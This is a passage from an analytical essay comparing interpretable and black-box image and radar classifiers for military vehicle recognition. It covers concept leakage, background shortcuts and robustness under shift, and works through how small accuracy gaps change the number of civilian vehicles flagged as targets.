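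This attack required access to the model and didn't change its output, so an enemy would gain little from it directly. The other experiment is more troubling because it involves no enemy. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training pictures, as happens when pictures come from different sources. People can hardly see the difference. When the network then received an uncompressed picture of one of those species, its similarity scores dropped sharply. It had learned to use the traces of compression, and the display of matching patches didn't reveal this.

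An army could make the same mistake. Its pictures of enemy launchers might come from compressed drone video, and those of civilian lorries from clean commercial photographs. The officer would see launch tubes matched with launch tubes and be satisfied, even though part of the score came from the video format. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also found that training on altered pictures made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

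Some methods narrow down what a prototype responds to. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) identifies which visual characteristics matter for each prototype. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several patches for each prototype instead of one, so that a person can see what the patches share, such as a shade of blue. If six patches for "launch tubes" share only dust, the engineer has found a problem. But if all six came from the same drone, they would also share the effects of that drone's image compression, and seeing six patches instead of one would not make those effects easier to notice.

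### Networks that name what they see

A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on each of a list of named concepts that people have chosen, then computes its output from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe these steps as two functions, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where x is the picture, ĉ is the set of concept scores and ŷ is the output.

Suppose the concepts are "turret", "tracks", "gun barrel" and "digger arm", and the second stage is a points system that multiplies their scores by 3, 2, 3 and −6 and adds the results. Any total above 3 means "military". Given a picture of an excavator, the first stage misidentifies the rotating cab as a turret (0.9), detects the tracks (0.95), detects almost no barrel (0.1) and largely misses the arm, which is folded against the cab (0.2). The total is 2.7 + 1.9 + 0.3 − 1.2 = 3.7, so the output is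 "military". An operator who notices the arm can set its score to 1, which lowers the total to −1.1 and changes the output to "civilian".

This design lets a person put their own knowledge into the model more directly than any other discussed here. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, which radiologists grade for arthritis using ten features such as bone spurs. Supplying the recorded values for two features cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Those values came from expert readings already in the data, so the simulation measured the effect of accurate corrections but not how often a hurried operator would make them.

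Corrections don't always help, and their effect depends heavily on how engineers train the two stages. Engineers can train the second stage separately on the true concepts, train it on the first stage's predictions, or train both stages together by minimising the error in the final output plus λ times the error in the concepts. With a small λ, joint training can make the output more accurate at the expense of the concepts. In one knee model trained this way, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the results slightly worse, so an operator who correctly fixes a concept in such a model could make its output worse. Corrections also worked less well when the second stage was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues couldn't say why. This is a problem for armies because the weighted sum is the version that people can read.

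The design can reduce reliance on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted pictures of each bird species onto one type of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. An ordinary network then misclassified 63 per cent of the test pictures, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. This is probably because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training. "Tracks" would likewise appear on tanks in the desert and diggers in towns. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

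Someone has to label the concepts in every training picture. For the birds, Koh and colleagues took a shortcut by giving all pictures of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote. An army that did this would label every picture of a certain tank "gun barrel", even when a wall hides the barrel. The network could then learn to report a barrel when none is visible.

### What a concept score can hide

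An operator who sees "turret: 0.06" will assume that the number is about turrets. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example where this kind of assumption fails. A model scored handwritten digits on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then used those scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the scores should have been useless, but they helped to predict the answer. Researchers call this leakage. Similarly, in a set of pictures of vans without turrets, the first stage might give delivery vans a turret score of about 0.03 and army signals vans about 0.06. The second stage can then learn that 0.06 means "military".

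*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed the effect on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the class by design. A model that used the fractional scores still classified accurately. When the researchers cut the scores down to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the comparison into a definition:

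leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty about the class y. The formula measures leakage as the amount that uncertainty falls when someone who already has the yes-or-no answers c also gets the fractional scores ĉ. Leakage is zero if the scores add no information about y.

This suggests the simple remedy of passing on only yes or no. But when a turret is half hidden, a yes or no loses the uncertainty that a fraction would record. *Promises and Pitfalls* also concludes that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take.

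Training the stages separately seems to help more. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one concept each on the same knee X-rays. The true value of a single concept predicts the arthritis grade rather badly, with errors of 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept. Models whose stages were trained together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have contained more information about the grade than the named concept does. Models with separately trained stages performed about as well as the true concept would, and Margeloiu and colleagues think separate training may be the only method that makes these models work as intended.

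Even so, separate training does not ensure that the network finds a concept in the right place. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which pixels affected each concept. Even in separately trained models, the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. Saliency maps are weak evidence, as Rudin's husky example shows, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that these methods may suit the task poorly. But an army would want to know whether the network detects "tracks" from the tracks or from the hull above them, especially once the enemy starts changing hulls.

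Ordinary testing won't reveal leakage, because leakage doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that classified people as male partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper proposes a test that a defence ministry could copy, in which engineers train one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the second classifier performs better, the predicted concepts contain extra information.

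Other measures detect different kinds of extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates the extra information a concept's score contains about the class from what it contains about other concepts, as when the score for "tracks" also contains information about the turret. None of these measures is yet a settled standard. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

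A model can also get a good leakage score by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, with one training run each, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the output from the image instead of from its concepts. A ministry that ranked bids by leakage alone would have picked the model whose concepts explained the least. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that several designs include such a bypass. Koh and colleagues had considered one for cases where the list of concepts is incomplete, but saw the drawback. If the second stage also receives the image, it may repeat the old mistake even after the operator corrects "digger arm".

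### How much stays opaque in larger models?

Vision-language models are large networks trained on pictures together with text. They can score how well a phrase such as "a vehicle with a turret" fits a picture, and engineers can use those scores as concepts, which removes much of the labelling work. But the meaning of "turret" then comes from the captions in the training data, some of which presumably describe castles, rather than from examples the army chose. Checking that the scores are usually right is not enough either, because even accurate concepts can leak, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* points out.

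The part that people can read stays small. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the second stage was a weighted sum of 112 concepts for each of 200 species, or 22,400 weights in total. The image network in front of it has more than 20 million adjustable numbers. Replacing that network with a vision-language model can raise the number to hundreds of millions or more without changing the readable stage. The larger network may well recognise turrets more reliably, but nobody can follow how it does so. The same is true of prototypes attached to a larger image network.

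Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may not understand the full path from picture to feature, but they answer that the person can look at the picture and verify that the feature is there. This is a good answer when a turret is in plain view and an officer has time to look. It doesn't help with the difference between 0.03 and 0.06, or with traces of compression that no one can see. With an autonomous weapon, engineers have to verify the features beforehand.

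Rule lists, points systems and additive models are fully interpretable, but prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are interpretable only in the steps after feature extraction. An army that buys either of these networks for camera images should state this limit in the contract. For a concept bottleneck, it can also require that the stages be trained separately and that the image affect the output only through the concepts. Its own engineers can test whether the concept values leak extra information, how the model responds to changes in image compression, and whether correcting wrong concepts improves the output.

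## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on military recognition tasks?

On structured data, such as radar tracks, interpretable models probably lose almost no accuracy. On images, interpretable networks have come within about three percentage points of black boxes on standard tests and have sometimes beaten them. But standard tests overstate the accuracy of every kind of model. One black-box radar classifier scored 97 per cent in familiar surroundings and 23 per cent in new ones. A three-point gap is hard to interpret when accuracy can drop that much.

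The gap also depends on how readable the model has to be. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write the engineer's problem as

minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

Here c(m) is the error of model m, L(m) measures how hard the model is to read (for a decision tree, perhaps the number of questions), and ℓ is the limit the user sets. Solving the problem for every ℓ gives a curve that shows how much accuracy is lost as the limit tightens. On the same training data, the best rule list of up to 20 lines can't do worse than the best list of up to five.

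A small gap in accuracy can also be due to chance. In the invented trial of two vehicle classifiers, the network got 20 more pictures right out of 1,000. Suppose the models disagreed on 120 pictures, with the network right on 70 and the points model on 50. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and leads of about 11 pictures (the square root of 120) would be common in either direction. A lead of 20 suggests the network is more accurate but doesn't establish it. If they disagreed on only 40 pictures and the network was right on 30, the same lead would be strong evidence that the network is more accurate.

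### Tracks and intercepted signals

An intercepted radar signal, like a radar track, can reach the classifier as a row of numbers once a receiver has measured the signal's frequency, pulse length and the time between pulses. Civilian data tables have the same form, so they can substitute for military ones, though imperfectly.

Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer is strongest for data of this kind. Rudin and colleagues add that even logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a probability, is often hard to beat after minor preparation of the columns. Rudin reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that two more complex methods, boosting and support vector machines, did no better than logistic regression on the New York grid data.

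Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, fitted models of increasing complexity, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, to each of 52 public datasets. On all 52, extra complexity lowered the training error at first, then hardly changed it. The turning point was often a good level of complexity to choose. The study compares small models with larger ones of the same family, so it doesn't directly measure the gap to a neural network, but it does suggest that much of the complexity engineers could add would bring no benefit.

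Unlike a loan record, a real track is a sequence. An engineer who reduces it to average speed and height discards the turns and climbs, which a network that reads the whole sequence might use to be more accurate. A fair test would therefore give the black box the full track and let the designers of the interpretable model choose their own summary, such as the number of sharp turns in the last minute.

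### Why the gap can vanish

Statisticians call the existence of many different but about equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the class of models the engineer considers, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance. If the best classifier gets 6 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 7 per cent wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set.

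A large Rashomon set, the set of nearly best models, is likely to contain a simple model. Each model can be pictured as a point in a space where models that give similar outputs are close together. If simple models are flexible enough, every point has one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set also contains a whole ball of radius δ, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must lie inside it and is therefore one of the nearly best models. The argument needs both a large set and simple models that can approximate the complex ones.

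Noise helps meet the first condition. In this literature, noise means that the same measurements can go with different labels. For example, a military transport and a cargo plane may have the same speed, height and heading. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps by which noise leads to simpler models.

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less stable. A model that misclassifies a share e of cases has a loss with variance e(1 − e), and flipping each label with probability ρ raises its error to e + ρ(1 − 2e). With e at 5 per cent and ρ at 20 per cent, the error becomes 23 per cent and the variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. On 1,000 cases, the typical chance error in the score goes from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.
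2. The less stable the error, the more a model's results on new data tend to fall short of its results in training.
3. The engineer notices this on held-out data and switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, nearly best models make up a larger share of the total, which improves the chance that an even simpler one is among them.

In the 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues checked the fourth step on 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and counted all the small trees that performed nearly as well as the best one. On average, there were more of these trees when there was more noise. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and they tested mainly trees and linear models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many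 Good Models* (2024) adds that the argument holds even when a complicated process produced the data, because an engineer still has to simplify the model to avoid fitting the noise.

When an interpretable model matches a black box because the data are noisy, neither may be accurate enough for an army to use. Suppose 15 per cent of tracks have measurements that fit "military" and "civilian" equally well. No model can then classify more than about 92.5 per cent correctly, because the measurements contain no further information for even a black box to use. A new sensor that separates the ambiguous tracks could make the black box more accurate than the interpretable model again, so the army would have to repeat the comparison after the upgrade.

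The 2019 paper recommends running several standard methods as a quick check before searching for a simple model that is also accurate. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the search is more likely to succeed. A ministry could ask for those scores before it pays anyone to build an interpretable model.

### Does the argument reach raw images?

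In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin separates noisy problems, where nobody can predict the outcome with certainty, from non-noisy ones. Predicting where a manhole will catch fire is noisy, while recognizing a chair in a picture is not. She accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in image recognition, so her argument gives an army little reason to expect a small accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes on clear pictures of tanks.

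Military pictures are often unclear, however. A lorry that covers 20 pixels of thermal video may look the same as a rocket launcher at that size, so the pixels don't show which it is. In that respect a bad picture is more like a radar track than a photograph of a chair. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) offers some support from physics. It describes a neural network that classifies phases of matter from experimental data. When the researchers penalised complexity more heavily, the network's more complex branches dropped out and its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

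But noise meets only the first condition. No short rule list over pixels can imitate an image network, so the second condition fails unless the "simple" models are themselves networks of some readable design. Retraining an ordinary image network from different random starting values may produce many networks with about the same accuracy, none of them readable. Researchers have begun to explore sets made up only of readable designs. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) starts from one trained prototype network, and *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) looks for sets of concept bottleneck models. Such sets could help an army choose among readable models, but finding out whether the best of them matches the best black box requires testing both on the same images.

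### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image by combining the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. Researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a set of these images showing ten military vehicles, since the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released it in the late 1990s. In the standard test, the radar points down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images. Deep networks now classify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

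Few studies seem to compare interpretable and black-box models directly on the same radar images. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do so in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*. Their model uses an ordinary deep network to extract features, separates them into components that correspond to groups of scattering centres, such as corners and cylinders, and classifies the vehicle from a weighted sum. The table compares its accuracy on MSTAR with the best rival score they list for the same number of training images.

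| Training images per vehicle type | Interpretable model (%) | Best rival (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.25 | 88.16 | +4.09 |
| 20 | 96.37 | 96.04 | +0.33 |
| 30 | 96.78 | 94.63 | +2.15 |
| 40 | 97.40 | 97.85 | −0.45 |
| 80 | 99.67 | 98.80 | +0.87 |
| 220 | 99.96 | 98.14 | +1.82 |

A rival model that trained on all the available images also reached 99.96 per cent. On these figures the black boxes have no meaningful lead, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues were testing their own model, and the many blanks in their list of rivals suggest that they took the scores from earlier papers, whose training conditions may have differed. The rival that tied at 99.96 receives scattering centres as an extra input, and its designers called it interpretable, so the tie isn't clearly between an interpretable model and a black box. A person also can't follow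 how the deep network in Wang and colleagues' model extracts its features.

On satellite radar images of six kinds of ship, the interpretable model classified 85 per cent correctly and the best rival 57 per cent. But that average hides the model's failure to recognise any of the general cargo ships and its score of only 31 per cent on fishing vessels. If every kind of ship counts equally, the best scores are 66 per cent for the interpretable model and 56 per cent for its rivals. Even that lead over well-known networks is surprising enough that someone else should repeat the test before a navy relies on the result.

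MSTAR is now too easy a test to show which good models are better, and newer datasets are harder. ATRNet-STAR contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scenery. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained two networks on part of this dataset, and both scored about 91 per cent on its standard test. The dataset's makers report 96 per cent for one of these designs when it is trained on all the data. Both networks are black boxes, and Wang and colleagues didn't use ATRNet-STAR, so their results can't be combined with Shaya's to give an accuracy gap on the harder data.

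### Photographs and drone video

Civilian photographs have to be used as a substitute for drone video. Chen and colleagues trained prototype networks to identify 196 models of car, and the networks' accuracy was within 3 per cent of that of the corresponding black boxes. Three prototype networks combined reached 91.4 per cent, compared with 91.3 to 92.8 per cent for three of the leading black boxes of the time. An officer using the combination has three sets of matches to read instead of one.

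Part of the loss seems to come from replacing each learned prototype with a real image patch. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) compared several interpretable networks and found that the existing ones all lost accuracy at that step. The paper's design avoided the loss by not forcing prototypes into a fixed structure. This design nearly matched the underlying black box on some datasets and beat it on others. However, the designers ran these tests themselves, and looser prototypes may be harder for an officer to interpret.

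The car results are consistent with Rudin's view that such networks need not lose accuracy, but also with a small loss. They come from photographs in which the car is usually large and in plain view, whereas a vehicle seen from a drone may be tiny, half hidden by a tree or covered by a net. These conditions could widen the accuracy gap if a black box can use faint cues that no stored patch captures, or narrow it if they destroy the cues that both kinds of model use.

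Identifying fighters is harder still, because whether a man carrying a bag is a fighter often depends on facts that no picture shows. An interpretable model might well be as accurate as a black box on that task, since both would lack the information needed to tell.

The quality of the sensor may matter more than the type of model. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a former naval officer, reports that image recognition for sonar failed because the sensor data were poor, and argues that data are the main constraint on military AI. If he is right, an army that wants fewer mistakes might gain more from a better camera than from switching to a black box.

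### High scores from the ground around the vehicle

On radar images, the test scores behind these gaps are a poor measure of how well a model recognises the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs enough to identify it. Researchers have warned about this since 2004, and in later work that Shaya cites, accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when the test images had different ground.

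The makers of ATRNet-STAR collected images in several places partly to avoid this flaw, but it persists in the standard test. With the vehicle removed, the network still scored 63 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on two simple kinds of scenery and tested them in factories, towns and woodland:

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes (%) | Accuracy in new scenes (%) |
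|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

Blanking out the background lowered accuracy by two points in familiar scenes and raised it by eight in new ones. A buyer who looked only at the familiar scenes would have missed the gain. The gap between an interpretable model and a black box could reverse in the same way if the black box's lead came from using the background. The experiment shows that a constraint that lowers the benchmark score can raise accuracy in the field, which is relevant because interpretable models are also constrained. But the vehicle-only network is itself a black box, so the experiment doesn't show that interpretable models do better in new places.

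Equal scores can also mislead. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 99.1 per cent on whole MSTAR images, the same as a network first trained on ordinary photographs. When the vehicles were removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 79 per cent and the other network 73. A buyer who compared only the usual scores would not know that SARATR-X made more use of the background. Wang and colleagues' score of 99.96 per cent may also depend partly on the background, since trees and rough ground scatter radar waves too.

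Accuracy also falls when the radar views a target from an angle far from any in the training images. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles from which the radar had taken them. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training at more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

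Adding training images of some vehicle types at a new angle made networks worse at recognising the other types from that angle. With a 45-degree difference between training and test angles, networks recognised 22 per cent of vehicles when no type had training images at the test angle. When 30 of the 40 types did have such images, recognition of the other ten fell to 9 per cent, and the networks assigned about 90 per cent of their images to one of the 30. Armies presumably collect more images of enemy launchers than of local delivery vans. If the vans are the missing types, a network may label them as military vehicles. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the nearest library angle is too far away. This doesn't require a better network, because the operator already knows the angle, and it would work equally well with an interpretable model.

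### Do interpretable models hold up better under shift?

Rudin and colleagues argue, plausibly, that when the data change, users have much more trouble correcting a black box than an interpretable model. The third line of the invented rule list for air-defence tracks labels anything below 100 metres and above 250 km/h as military. If the enemy starts sending drones at 180 km/h, the list will miss every low-flying one. An engineer can find the line responsible and change it the same afternoon, although a lower speed limit will also mislabel more rescue helicopters as military. But the list will already have failed as completely as a black box might have, and the repair will come too late for an autonomous weapon already in flight.

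In the compression experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, three prototype networks scored 80 to 82 per cent on test pictures with the same pattern of compression as the training pictures. On the original pictures they scored 45 to 50 per cent, a loss of 31 to 36 points. A readable design therefore does not by itself prevent a large loss of accuracy. There are no black-box scores for comparison, so an ordinary network might have lost more or less.

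The background experiment by Koh and colleagues is more informative because it tested both kinds of model on the same change in background. The concept bottlenecks beat the ordinary network by 13 to 15 points, much more than the usual benchmark gap. But the concept bottlenecks were still wrong about half the time, and the pictures were artificial. An army that chose "tracks" and "turret" as its concepts could also lose this advantage once the enemy starts covering turrets.

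An enemy can look for the change that most reduces a model's accuracy. Moving to a different setting may be enough, since in Shaya's test the network that saw whole images recognised only 24 per cent of vehicles in factory scenes, even though nobody had tried to deceive it. The theoretical work by Hsu and colleagues gives neither kind of model a clear advantage against deliberate disguise. It would be more informative to test an interpretable model and a black box on the same targets, using nets, decoys and dummy barrels.

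The evidence is too mixed for an army to assume that the interpretable model will degrade less, so it would have to test both models on its own task. It could train them on images from some places and angles and test them on others, with and without camouflage. It could also run Shaya's two controls on each model, blanking out the vehicle in one and the background in the other, which takes only two extra training runs per setting. These tests would give a separate accuracy gap for each condition. If the black box led by two points in familiar scenes and trailed by five in new ones, the figure to use would depend on where the army expected to fight.

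## What does an accuracy gap cost civilians?

A classifier whose raw accuracy is one percentage point lower than another's may mark 50% more civilian vehicles as targets. How many people that harms depends partly on how many civilians are on the road and partly on what happens after a vehicle is marked and before any strike.

Take an invented case in which a force's software looks at 10,000 vehicles, 500 of them military and 9,500 civilian. Engineers have built a black box. Their best interpretable model might turn out to be close behind it or a long way behind:

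| | Black box | Close interpretable model | Distant interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Specificity | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Military vehicles flagged | 480 | 470 | 470 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 190 | 285 | 950 |
| Raw accuracy | 97.90% | 96.85% | 90.20% |

The close model is 1.05 points less accurate than the black box and flags 95 more civilian vehicles, an increase of 50 per cent. The distant model is 7.7 points less accurate and flags five times as many as the black box. Raw accuracy obscures these differences because it counts every vehicle equally. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would score 95 per cent, well above the distant model. Specificity can also obscure the differences, since a fall from 98 to 97 per cent raises the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2 to 3 per cent.

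### How much civilian traffic there is

The share of vehicles that are military is the base rate, here 5 per cent. If b is the base rate, then

civilian vehicles flagged per military vehicle flagged = ((1 − specificity) / sensitivity) × ((1 − b) / b)

For the black box this gives 0.40, so 28 per cent of its flags are on civilian vehicles. If only 50 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, it would flag 48 of them and 199 civilian ones, so four flags in five would be wrong. If 9,500 were military, it would flag ten civilian vehicles and the close model would flag 15. The close model flags about 50 per cent more civilian vehicles in every case, which is 95 more in the first case but five more in the last. A test set with equal numbers of each kind, like the 1,000 pictures in the earlier example, doesn't show a buyer how much these results depend on the mix of vehicles.

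Military planners already consider whether civilians are likely to be nearby when they judge how capable software must be. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a book on Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says people told her that in a war at sea, they would accept software that could detect a ship without identifying it, once commercial ships had had time to leave the area. They would be much less tolerant in a city. Their argument is sound as long as the civilians really have left, but on land, at least, forces have been wrong about that. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) mentions families who were hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting when the military believed that no civilians were there.

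### Between the flag and the strike

After software flags a vehicle, people can still discard a false positive at any point before they order an attack. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps on the platform that grew out of Project Maven. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A person can then check the label, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

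A force may also have too few weapons to strike every flagged vehicle. If the army in the example can strike only 100 of them and picks them at random, it will hit about 28 civilian vehicles with the black box, 38 with the close model and 67 with the distant one. Because the number of strikes is fixed, the army now hits only about a third more civilian vehicles with the close model than with the black box, but it also destroys ten fewer military vehicles.

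Now suppose that the army has plenty of weapons and that people review every flag. If reviewers catch 20 per cent of the black box's false positives, 152 civilian vehicles remain. To get down to 152 with the close model, they must catch about 47 per cent, and with the distant model 84 per cent. The general formula is

catch rate needed = 1 − (1 − r) × (F₁ / F₂)

where r is the catch rate with the black box, F₁ the number of civilian vehicles it flags and F₂ the number that the interpretable model flags. If reviewers caught none of the black box's mistakes, they would still have to catch a third of the close model's. If they caught half of the black box's, they would need to catch two-thirds. Whether reading a model helps people this much is a question for experiments.

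Reviewers can reach a high catch rate by rejecting nearly everything. If they threw out 47 per cent of the close model's flags at random, they would cut the civilian total to 152 but also discard 219 of the 470 military vehicles. An army therefore has to measure how often reviewers reject real targets as well as how often they reject civilian vehicles. Suppose that reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of the real targets that the black box flags, which leaves 456. To keep 456 with the close model, they could reject only 3 per cent. So they would have to be much better at spotting civilian vehicles and slightly better at recognising military ones. With the distant model, they would also have more than twice as many flags to review, 1,420 instead of 670.

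Dorsey (2025) observes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people often treat the errors of decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume a human will correct them. In the example, a human checks every flag and still misses 152 civilian vehicles. With an autonomous weapon, nobody reviews the flags, so the comparison is again 190 civilian vehicles against 285.

### When conditions change

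The black box may lose its lead in unfamiliar places. Say its specificity falls there to 95 per cent while the close model's stays at 97, and let s be the share of vehicles that the software meets in such conditions. Without review, the two models flag equal numbers of civilian vehicles when

190 × (1 − s) + 475 × s = 285

which gives s = 1/3. Above that share, the close model does less harm. This assumes that the interpretable model holds up perfectly, and the evidence on that is mixed. If its specificity also slipped, to 96 per cent, the break-even share would rise to a half. The distant model never catches up, because even if every vehicle were unfamiliar the black box would flag 475 civilian ones and the distant model 950.

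Review and shift can together make up the difference when neither would alone. If reviewers catch 20 per cent of false positives with the black box and 30 per cent with the close model, the close model does better once about a fifth of the vehicles are unfamiliar. A commander may find it hard to tell when that share has been reached. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that human operators can't always see a system's performance getting worse.

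### What a stricter threshold costs

An army that wants the close model can raise its threshold until it flags no more civilian vehicles than the black box. Suppose this lowers its sensitivity from 94 to 86 per cent. It then flags 190 civilian vehicles, as the black box does, instead of 95 more, but it misses 70 military vehicles, 50 more than the black box. A buyer can't see this trade-off if each model is tested at only one setting, so a fair trial has to run both at many settings.

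Wood assumes that a force acting in good faith will choose a strict setting. That is reasonable when a missed target is only a lost opportunity, but a missed rocket launcher may fire on the army's own troops or on a town. Troops under fire call for air support, and Lewis and Ilachinski found that air strikes tend to harm more civilians per incident than other kinds of force. In Afghanistan, some strikes that began in self-defence continued after the danger had passed. A commander who knows that a launcher is somewhere in an orchard, but not which vehicle it is, may also shell the whole orchard.

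Precautions meant to protect civilians can increase the harm to them. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm then rose overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers.

Still, protecting civilians doesn't have to make a force less effective, since a missile that hits a removal van is wasted. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), cites a finding that as the rate of civilian harm in special operations fell, the rate of successful missions rose. Better intelligence could explain both changes, so the finding doesn't show that a stricter threshold would have the same effect.

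### The same mistake in every copy

Two copies of one model make the same mistakes if they receive the same picture and run at the same settings, whereas two human analysts often make different ones. If the army required two drones to flag a vehicle before anyone struck it, and the drones' errors were independent, the black box's false-positive rate would fall from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, or from 190 civilian vehicles in 9,500 to about four. The army would also miss about 19 more military vehicles. But if both drones carried the same model and filmed from a similar angle, nearly all 190 false positives would remain. The second drone helps only if something differs, such as the angle, the sensor or the model.

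Repetition may also make the harm very uneven. The 190 vehicles might include hardly any buses but most of the district's well-drilling lorries, because a raised drilling mast looks like a launcher. Well drillers would then face a far higher risk than the average of 2 per cent. An interpretable model repeats its mistakes just as consistently, but it may be easier to repair once someone notices the pattern.

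At the same error rate, more strikes produce more errors. CSIS says the 1,000 or more targets of the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before the Maven platform. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. According to GZERO Media (2026), large language models raised the number of targets the platform could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and claimed that all were legitimate, but reporters documented the destruction of civilian facilities.

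If a force halves the share of its strikes that hit civilians but carries out five times as many strikes, two and a half times as many strikes will hit civilians. A more accurate model can therefore do more harm than a less accurate one if commanders respond to its accuracy by attacking more often. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, written on behalf of a group that campaigns for binding rules, Hehir (2026) makes the related complaint that armed forces weigh civilian harm one strike at a time. A thousand attacks that are each judged acceptable can then add up to total harm that nobody assessed.

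### How misidentification harms civilians

The best evidence on how these mistakes happen comes from wars in which people identified most of the targets. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military and where Lewis and Ilachinski work, has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. From 2006 to 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried and failed to reduce this harm. They had assumed that civilians died because they were near real targets, but in about half the incidents the forces had mistaken civilians for the target and attacked them. More precise weapons don't help in such cases, because they are more likely to hit the civilians they are aimed at.

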